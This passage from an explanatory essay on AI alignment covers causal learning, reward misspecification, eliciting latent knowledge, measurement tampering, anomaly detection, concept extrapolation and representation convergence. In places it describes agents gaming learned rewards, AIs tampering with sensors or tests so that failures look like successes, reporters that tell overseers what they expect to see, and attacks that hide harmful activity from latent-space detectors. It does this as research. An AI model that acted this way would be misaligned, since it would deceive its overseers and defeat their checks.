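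The theorem still allows an analyst to learn about causes from records if some causal knowledge comes with them. Suppose the records include blood pressure, and the analyst knows from outside the data that the doctors' choices depended on nothing else that affects survival. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure. Averaging the results over all patients gives the correct 25% and 40%.

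Armstrong's AI can experiment, so it doesn't have to rely on records. It can change the word on a picture and find that the face stays the same. If it still receives rewards, it can also find out what the reward depends on. But if a program assigns the rewards by reading the word, the AI will correctly conclude that the word causes the reward and still have the wrong objective.

### Looking for causes in several datasets

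A system that can't experiment may still have data from different places, where circumstances have changed some things but not others. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to use these differences. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Engineers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys this information.

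Invariant risk minimization keeps the datasets apart and calls each one an environment. It divides the system into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. If *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, the method has to

minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* is the best classifier for the features Φ in every environment

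Grass fails this condition because its best weight differs from country to country. The remaining features should be those with a stable relation to the label.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three numbers. *X*₁ varies at random with variance σ². *Y*, the number to be predicted, is *X*₁ plus noise that also has variance σ². *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise with variance 1. So *X*₁ is a cause of *Y*, and *X*₂ is an effect of it, like a fairly accurate measurement. In one environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. The best weights for predicting *Y* are:

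| Features used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *X*₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Ordinary training uses both features but relies almost entirely on *X*₂, because here the measurement predicts *Y* much better than the cause does. If somebody then sets *X*₂ to a million, *Y* doesn't change, but the prediction rises to over 900,000. Invariant risk minimization picks the cause, because the weight is the same in both environments only when *X*₁ is used alone. Like *X*₂, complaints are a measurement, and they predict pain well until somebody interferes with the complaining.

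The exact problem is hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version adds a penalty to the error in each environment:

λ ‖∇_w *R*ₑ(*w* · Φ)‖², evaluated at *w* = 1

The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the error in that environment.

A standard test, described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), asks a network to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit is below five. 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads every digit perfectly scores 75%. The colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A network that goes by colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tried versions in which the colour's match with the label was stable and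 the digit's wasn't, and the practical method failed most clearly in those.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when even the exact method can be expected to fail. In their model, each example has some features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and *d* "environmental" features whose relation to it varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not from too few examples. If the features combine linearly, the method finds the right predictor when there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, it relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the right one.

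The number of environments matters because each one adds an equation that a combination of environmental features must satisfy to look stable. If there are no more equations than features, some combination can satisfy them all. Two countries might be enough to rule out grass if only grass varied. If the light and the cameras vary too, there are three features and two equations. Photographs have far more of these features than there are datasets available.

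The outlook is worse without linearity. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training data, but in sufficiently different environments gives the same answers on nearly all inputs as a predictor trained in the ordinary way. If the environmental features there have the opposite relation to the label, its accuracy is close to zero. The method therefore works only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case there is much less need to improve on ordinary training.

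Somebody also has to divide the data into environments, and to do this usefully they need some idea of what varies between them. No division would work for Armstrong's faces, because the smile and the word agree in every training picture. Both are therefore stable in every environment, and invariance can't choose between them because it only eliminates correlates that vary.

### What a capable agent must have learned

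Perhaps nobody needs to design a method for finding causes, because any sufficiently capable system must already have learned them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and Friedl and colleagues build on their theorem.

Their agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number measuring how well it did. The decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, but the best decision depends on the environment. Somebody changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or choosing between such changes at random. The agent learns which change has occurred, but it can't retrain. For almost all tasks of this kind, if the agent makes the best decisions after every such change to every variable, the whole causal structure behind the utility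 can be worked out from its decisions.

The proof treats the agent as an oracle and works out what it must know from the points at which its decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will survive and wins 1 if it is right. Let *p* be the survival rate if everyone gets the drug. If *p* is below ½, the agent bets on death when everyone gets the drug. When a different intervention makes every patient survive, it bets on survival. Now let chance apply the drug with probability *q* and the other intervention with probability 1 − *q*. The patient survives with probability

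*qp* + (1 − *q*)

The best bet changes when this equals ½, which happens at *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)). If the agent switches at *q* = ⅔, then *p* is 25%, as in the earlier example. Any agent that always bets correctly reveals *p* in this way. Repeating the procedure for each variable, with the others held fixed, shows which variables affect which.

Real agents make mistakes. If the agent's utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned a less complete model.

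Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its rules don't change. The agent accepts goals made up of a sequence of up to *n* steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

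√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = ½ and δ = 10%, the limit is about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.03 when *n* is 501. Agents that can complete longer sequences must therefore have learned more accurate models.

In the proof, the agent again has a choice. It must repeat an action *n* times, and it can aim to get a certain result either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. As *r* rises, an ideal agent switches from the second aim to the first when *r* is near the typical number of times the result occurs. Dividing the value of *r* at the switch by *n* gives an estimate of the result's probability. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model this way even though the agent failed completely at some goals. An agent that aims only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a model. *General Agents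 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

The two theorems differ in how much causal knowledge they show an agent must have. An agent can pursue every goal in one environment without knowing which of two variables affects the other at the same moment, because both possibilities usually predict the same sequence of states. It needs that knowledge only to cope with changes to the environment. An agent could therefore be good at producing pictures with any combination of face and word without knowing which normally determines the other.

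Neither theorem gives an agent the right objective. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility is already known, and their procedure uses it to calculate the probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the model and the policy, and their theorem derives the model from the policy and the goal. A further theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that a causal model supports any objective that concerns its variables. A perfect model of moods, faces and captions would be equally useful to an AI whose objective is for people to be happy and to one whose objective is to write "happy", because nothing in the model marks which variable people value.

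### Means and ends

Causal knowledge does help with one mistake about what people value. People often choose something for its consequences, and a system without information about those consequences may infer that they want the thing itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees its user choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if the user likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if the user dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

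Marklund and colleagues show that this mistake can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though an AI that values the means to a goal might be expected to make progress towards it. Their example has three states. An agent waits in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0, until it gets the chance to move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can reach the goal, which gives a large reward *M*, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

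Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average and *M* is 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that a learned reward is correct except that it values the intermediate state at 5 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. By the learned reward, a full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest it could get. An error of 6 points is enough to cause this, even with a goal worth 100, because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

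Standard reward learning produces such errors systematically. It assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons can identify the reward under that assumption. But people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state, meaning the rewards a person expects to follow from it. They prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward equals this value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. The method then treats everything that leads to a goal as if it were a goal. With longer stretches, it learns a mixture of the reward and the value.

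In an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder to get a key. It climbed to the top and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to the key. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could make the same mistake. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. An AI that had learned to value these short exercises might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming to therapy.

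An assistant that knows vegetables affect health can at least suspect that a user who chooses them over ice cream wants them for their health benefits rather than for their own sake. It can then ask whether the user would still choose vegetables if the ice cream were equally healthy. Without the causal knowledge, it would have no reason to ask about health rather than colour or price. The user still has to answer, because this particular person may eat vegetables for another reason. The assistant also needs to know whether the user thinks vegetables are healthy, since someone who doesn't wouldn't choose them for their health.

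### When people see only the measurement

The user can answer that question because people can usually tell whether they like vegetables, but they can't always tell whether an AI has achieved what they wanted. On AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of an AI trained on videos, with higher rewards for videos of happy people. The objective that best fits this training is to produce such videos, and an AI that pursued it might fill the universe with them. Armstrong thinks an AI with a good model of the world could fairly easily find the alternative, that the videos are evidence of real people who are sometimes happy. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it. The alternative fits the training slightly less well, but far better than something unrelated, such as the movements of Jupiter's moons. Even if Armstrong is right, the AI still has to choose the objective that fits less well.

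*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when an agent sees only a distorted version of its reward. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*), but the agent observes *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)), where *C*ₛ describes how the signal changes before it reaches the agent. This formula can describe a broken sensor, a misled supervisor or an agent that tampers with its own reward.

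Without further assumptions, every policy can provably do badly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then every world has a counterpart in which each true reward is 1 minus the original and a different distortion produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and any behavior that earns a high reward in one earns a correspondingly low reward in the other. Its worst-case loss relative to the best policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

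Their remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states as well. If at most *k* states distort the reward and at least 2*k* + 1 states provide information about each state, most of the reports are correct and the agent can follow the majority. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough. If an agent tampered with a sensor, the high reward there would conflict with the reports from other states. But somebody has to know *k*, and a distortion that affects every source makes the majority wrong, just as shared errors make an ensemble wrong.

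*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK; Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that knows more than its supervisors. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The AI can predict what the camera will show after any plan. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks the same in both cases, but the AI's internal model may represent the difference. The designers therefore train a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

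At least two reporters fit the training data. A *direct translator* outputs what the AI's model implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. The two agree whenever the people who label the training data judge correctly.

Active querying settled such disagreements for cows and camels by asking a person about an input on which the candidates differed. Here it makes things worse, because the two reporters disagree only when the person would be wrong, for example when a picture has replaced the diamond. Asked about that case, the person looks at the video and says that the diamond is there, which counts as an error for the direct translator, although it is right, and a success for the human simulator. In general, if *h*(*x*) is the answer a person gives after seeing *x*, then every label collected from that person is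 *h*(*x*). The simulator predicts *h*(*x*) by definition, so no label can show that it is wrong.

To get a useful answer, the person needs different evidence, such as from opening the vault or weighing the diamond. Each new check catches tricks that earlier checks couldn't, but a simulator could also learn what people would believe after that check, so the problem remains for any tricks it misses. Friedl and colleagues' example of code with subtle bugs has the same problem, because the engineer's verdict is the only label available.

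Adding measurements doesn't solve this either. Suppose three sensors each wrongly report success in 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one failure in 1,000. If the AI also tampers with all three in one failure in 100, tampering accounts for about 10 in 11 of the failures that all three sensors report as successes.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether a system can recognise such cases. In one, the texts are Python functions and the measurements are whether they pass certain tests. Some functions pass because they are correct, while others redefine equality between values so that a wrong answer counts as right. The detector has to tell the two apart even though all the measurements are positive in both, and it gets no labels for the cases with tampering.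 Several techniques outperformed simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none reached the performance possible with the correct labels.

### Looking for unusual reasons

The most direct way to use the AI's knowledge is to look at how it arrives at its prediction. Ordinarily, a network predicts a picture of a diamond because its internal model contains a diamond. If a thief has put up a photograph, the network makes the same prediction for a different reason, and its internal activity may differ. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares that activity with the activity in a set of trusted cases. It can use the same scores as other out-of-distribution detectors, such as the Mahalanobis distance, but it looks for predictions made for unusual reasons rather than inputs that look unusual.

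In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could often recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, so the models still encoded knowledge that they had been trained not to output. These early results are encouraging, but the models had a clear signal for when to be wrong, and an AI that had learned to satisfy its sensors might not have one.

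Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors and tasks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique might be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

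Detectors also become less reliable when a model or its inputs are optimized to evade them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) describes attacks that search for inputs that make a language model misbehave while its internal activity looks normal. Against classifiers that look for harmful activity, the attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases caught from 100% to 0% while still making the model misbehave 90% of the time. Training an AI to score well on a detector would put similar pressure on its internal activity, even if nobody intended an attack.

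The method also fails if the network learned to predict the video without representing the diamond, because a detector then has no difference to find. Similarly, the CoinRun agent apparently learned to play without representing the coin.

When a detector works, it shows that the network has reached a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way. A guard might move the diamond to a safer room and connect the old screen to a camera there. The people watching would still see a diamond, but for a new reason, so the detector could score the guard's plan as high as the thief's. To tell the two plans apart, the system needs information about whether its owners want the diamond to stay in this vault or only to stay safe.

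## Carrying a value into a new description of the world

The guard and the owners of the vault at least agree on what a diamond is. That kind of agreement can end when a system learns more and replaces its whole description of the world with a better one. An objective it learned in the old terms may then have no clear meaning in the new ones.

### How concepts come apart

Suppose an AI looks after a family's car, which it recognises as the red one in the drive, and the family paints it blue. The AI has to work out that the colour was only a convenient way to recognise the car, and that the engine, number plate and owners haven't changed. People make this correction without thinking. It is much harder to work out what "human being" means when the AI describes the world in terms of quantum fields, with no people, bodies or cells among its variables.

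*Concept Extrapolation*, a primer by Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), gives an example between these extremes. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, and the heart was easy to check. Medical advances then separated these features, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now based on the brain, and it will have to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features like this one.

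Armstrong and Gorman use four terms for the problem and its solution:

- *Model splintering* occurs when features or concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another.
- *Value splintering* occurs when this makes a goal, reward or preference invalid.
- *Concept extrapolation* extends a concept to the new model while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.
- *Value extrapolation* does the same for a goal, reward or preference. Armstrong now calls it value generalisation.

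A small formula shows how a value splinters. Give each feature of death the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the AI score a person by

death = *a* × (heart stopped) + *b* × (brain dead) + *c* × (permanently unresponsive)

In the old records, the three features are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give every dead person a score of 1 and every living person a score of 0. During a transplant, only the heart has stopped, so the score is *a*, the heart's weight, which the records don't constrain at all.

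This is also underspecification, but it can have a different cause. In CoinRun, the situation changed while the agent's description of it, a grid of pixels, stayed the same. A concept can also splinter when the world stays the same and the system only adopts a better theory. An AI that recorded only heartbeats couldn't state the alternative definitions until it added the brain to its model. The added detail would cause no trouble if hearts and brains still always failed together, because every choice of weights would give the same answers.

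### Translating a utility function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an early attempt to repair such a break automatically. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things that its model contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not include atoms, so the agent can't tell which of the new states to prefer.

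Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the model does. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and an input signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He looks for a translation between the two models instead.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

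For each action *x*, let the matrix *T*₀ˣ give the probabilities of moving between states in the old model, and let *A*₀ give the probability of each observation in each state. *T*₁ˣ and *A*₁ do the same for the new model. The method has five steps:

1. Take a matrix φ that turns each new state into probabilities over old states, and a matrix ψ that does the reverse.
2. Check the movements. Translating a new state into old ones, applying the old model and translating back should give about the same result as the new model, so ψ*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. Likewise, φ*T*₁ˣψ should be close to *T*₀ˣ.
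3. Check the observations in the same way. *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁ψ to *A*₀.
4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the sum of all these differences, measured by KL divergence, as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that it translates into.

De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values. The best translation was:

| New cell | Old cell | New utility |
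|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The translation predicts some steps correctly. For example, new cell 4 translates into old cell 3, a step to the right leads to old cell 4, and this translates back into new cell 5, where the agent would really arrive. From the middle cell, a step to the right really leads to new cell 4, but the same procedure gives that cell a probability of only 36%, with 50% for new cell 5 and 14% for new cell 3. No translation can be perfect, because four cells can't reproduce all the movements among five.

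De Blanc admits that the agent might also have reason to stand in the new model's fourth cell, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old model. His method picks out the right end because step 3 matches states that look alike, and the agent can see when it is at the end. If the goal had been old cell 3, the method would have given new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about ½, even though nobody had decided that the middle cell was half as good.

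This method is purely statistical by the definition used so far. It carries a goal into a new model without any information about what the goal is for. But it needs two models with nearly the same structure, and a value that depends only on that structure. In a model with only the states "alive" and "dead", a transplant patient with a stopped heart would match "dead" by the missing pulse and "alive" by the recovery a day later. The method would weigh these two matches by how strongly each affects the sum in step 4, which has nothing to do with why people care about death.

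De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and that somebody understood the old model well enough to assign utilities to its states.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a later definition of translation. Suppose that λ(ξ) lists the values of a person's features for a course of events ξ, and λ̂(ξ) lists the values of the AI's features for the same events. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ for which

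Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

If the person's value is a weighted sum of their features, the matrix turns it into a weighted sum of the AI's features. This is possible only if the AI's features capture every distinction that the person's features make, so an AI that records only pulses cannot translate brain death into its own features.

### Facts can do without a concept, but values can't

When scientists carried concepts into new theories, they could judge the results by their predictions. Physicists kept the concept of heat and refined it, while biologists dropped vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force, and lost nothing by it. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong argues that predictions aren't enough to judge whether a value has been carried over correctly. An AI may find that it predicts people's behaviour better without the concept of suffering. But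 if its goal is to prevent human suffering, it must not conclude that there is nothing left to prevent. Some feature or combination of features in the new model has to take over the role of suffering.

Armstrong puts the contrast formally. An agent describes the world by a set of features *F* and has a utility function *V* that depends on them. It also has a history *h* of observations, which may show that its features no longer fit. *Empirical generalisation* updates the features:

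(*F*, *h*) → *F*′

*Value generalisation* has to update the utility function as well:

(*F*, *V*, *h*) → (*F*′, *V*′)

The new features *F*′ are good if they help the agent achieve its original goal, which the agent can test by trying them. For example, the score in Pac-Man is enough to define a goal, but an agent that tracked only the score would play badly and could notice this. No observation provides a similar test for *V*′. In a boat race where circling endlessly earns the most points, an agent can learn from experience that circling scores well, but not that the designers wanted it to finish the race. Armstrong concludes that even unlimited computation and observation would leave moral choices to make.

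Armstrong thinks an AI can't succeed by updating only its values and ignoring the rest of its model. Smiling goes along with feeling happy, certain hormones, changes in the brain and telling people that one is happy. To extend a goal from smiles to happiness, the AI has to learn how these features depend on one another and how each could change without the others. Similarly, in the transplant case, doctors could base the definition of death on the brain because they knew what a heart does for a brain and that a machine can do it for a few hours.

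This is the strongest argument that correcting an objective requires a semantic world-model. A detector can show that smiles and happiness no longer occur together, and diversification can produce a classifier for each. But to decide what to do about a drug that makes people smile, we need to know what else it does to them. A system that has learned only which features used to occur together has no information about those other effects, because the drug is new.

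*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) supports part of the argument with a theorem. Two models that agree about every attribute in their data must also agree about new attributes only if some structural assumption ties the new attributes to the old ones. By a related result, data that vary in only some directions determine a concept only in those directions. The formula for death has a similar limit. The old records vary in one direction, from none of the three features to all of them, which fixes the sum of the weights but not each weight.

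Armstrong also claims, less convincingly, that progress in value generalisation will help AI systems learn facts, but that progress in learning facts will probably not help with values. Yet his own argument requires knowledge of how smiles relate to hormones, which is factual. His reason for the claim is that such knowledge is usually implicit in a trained system, and designers need it to be explicit to build a goal on it. That is a real obstacle, but better tools for reading what a network has learned could reduce it. He hasn't yet tested the claim experimentally, and says the best test is to attempt the project.

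### Values about things that nobody observes

De Blanc could start from a model programmers had written. For human values, the old model is in people's heads, and neither the AI nor its designers can read it directly. John Wentworth described the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

People's models of the world consist mostly of *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe. They see light and infer trees, cars and other people's feelings. Their values concern these inferred things. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just look happy. This includes people they will never meet, so none of their choices will ever show that they care about those people. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting these undemonstrated values the value generalization problem, and argues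 that human values have a structure that helps with it.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way, but few of the pictures show it, and the person ranks that world low only when a mass grave appears in the news. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. A thinker from before modern science, for example, could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

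This resembles the diamond in the vault, where people's judgments can differ from the facts, except that the diamond exists and some latent variables refer to nothing. Suppose somebody cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model won't contain the variable the value depends on. Wentworth considers the question of what such latent variables correspond to, if anything, the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI.

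The problem is less severe for concepts that describe something real. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern, so studying one helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could find this pattern useful. If most of what people care about is like trees rather than ghosts, a system that learns to predict the world well might find the right variables without help.

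### Concepts that every good learner might find

That possibility is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* states it as three claims: distant parts of the world depend on only a small summary of what happens in any one place, these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is sure to survive translation. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them by different latent variables. Each variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts. The person's variable Λ is certain to be a function of the AI's variable, whatever the AI has chosen, if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

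- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- *Redundancy*: *X*₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium. We can find it by measuring either part, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one part gives us no further information about those in the other.

The proof starts from redundancy, which means that each part contains all the information about Λ. The AI's variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so it must contain everything they share, including the information about Λ. It therefore determines Λ. For the converse, the AI could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent variable, so Λ is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's variable only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ.

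This is a strong result because it applies to any AI that makes the right predictions, however strange its concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell show that it holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. But they assume that both sides make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and they point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

The approximate theorem limits the average error, but splintering concentrates the errors in the new cases. For example, death met both conditions while hearts and brains always failed together, with the heart as *X*₁ and the brain as *X*₂. Now suppose that one stopped heart in 100 belongs to a patient whose brain survives. A stopped heart then leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the brain, so the conditions still nearly hold. An AI whose latent variable is the state of the heart satisfies the approximate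 theorem, but it classifies all these patients as dead.

Other researchers have criticised the programme behind the theorem. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) formally proves several of Wentworth's earlier claims but questions how far the work has progressed and how relevant it is to alignment. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that the examples are too few and only loosely connected to the mathematics.

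### Do trained networks converge?

Experiments can test whether real systems find the same concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In one test, they took a set of captioned pictures and found, for each picture, the *k* others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for more capable models.

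*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size distorts some of this evidence. Many studies use measures that compare the similarities among all the inputs at once. These measures give a positive score even for unrelated networks, and the score rises with the number of dimensions a network uses to represent its inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so some layers will match well by chance.

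To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures and captions no longer matched, repeated the measurement and counted only the similarity above this chance level. The convergence in the global measures largely disappeared, but the overlap between lists of neighbours remained. This overlap is less affected by the problem because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* inputs, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. The distances to those neighbours did not converge, so networks seem to agree increasingly on which things are most alike, but not on how alike they are.

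Later studies dispute what models share and how much. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for larger structures by linking all the inputs in a tree with the shortest possible total length, and finds that these trees converge too. Koepke and colleagues argue that the models agree less, because the overlap between neighbours collapses when the test includes many more inputs.

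Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to the choice of measure. About 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the evidence from neighbours. The collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because in a larger set the ten nearest neighbours are closer and the comparison is finer. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a rise in global similarity with model size (0.68) into a fall (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

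*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they converge mainly in how they process their input, and most of all on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a global measure of similarity) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. But Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates this type of measure, so the comparison with untrained models is weaker evidence than it looks.

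These results make it plausible that a large network has variables close to many human concepts, although nobody put them there. A semantic world-model may therefore be a product of statistical learning rather than an alternative to it, which weakens any argument that people would have to build such a model by hand. The results do less to answer Armstrong, because two networks can agree that a patient with a stopped heart most resembles other patients in an operating theatre and still classify that patient differently. Agreement between networks also doesn't reveal which of their shared variables people value.

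### If there is no true value to find

Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series on Goodhart's law, that even complete knowledge of a person's brain would allow several accounts of what that person wants. Each account models the same physical system, and more than one may be acceptable. An AI can therefore compare one set of inferred values only with other inferred sets, not with a single true set. Translating a value from one model to another seems to require a value that already exists, which Steiner denies.

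Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour fits many combinations of wants and abilities, and hoped that a few assumptions about people would identify the right one. Steiner doesn't expect there to be one right combination. He wants the AI to choose among models of a person by learning how people want it to model them, which he calls their meta-preferences. He accepts that this is circular, since the AI has to interpret those preferences too.

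On this view, transplant surgery forced people to choose what "death" would mean, rather than revealing what it had meant all along, and they chose for reasons they could explain to one another. An AI in their place would have needed to know which reasons people accept, but not to find a hidden correct answer. Steiner thinks that the idea of human preferences breaks down where the models of a person disagree completely, and that the AI should keep the world out of such situations.

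A reader agreed that unfamiliar situations chosen to mislead are a serious problem, but objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. In those cases, an AI can't avoid unfamiliar situations even by doing nothing. For example, once doctors had a working heart-lung machine, they had to decide whether using it on a patient counted as killing, and refusing to use it was also a decision.

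Steiner says his view resembles Armstrong's in important ways. Both hold that human preferences are underdefined and that people may settle them in a way that seems good to them. Giving up the idea of a true value doesn't remove the need for translation. Steiner's *Goodhart* lists several unsolved problems, including how an AI could compare human preferences across ontologies and how it could find the people within a large model of the world. The AI has to find the people before it can learn how they want to be modeled.

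## What language models' knowledge of human concepts adds

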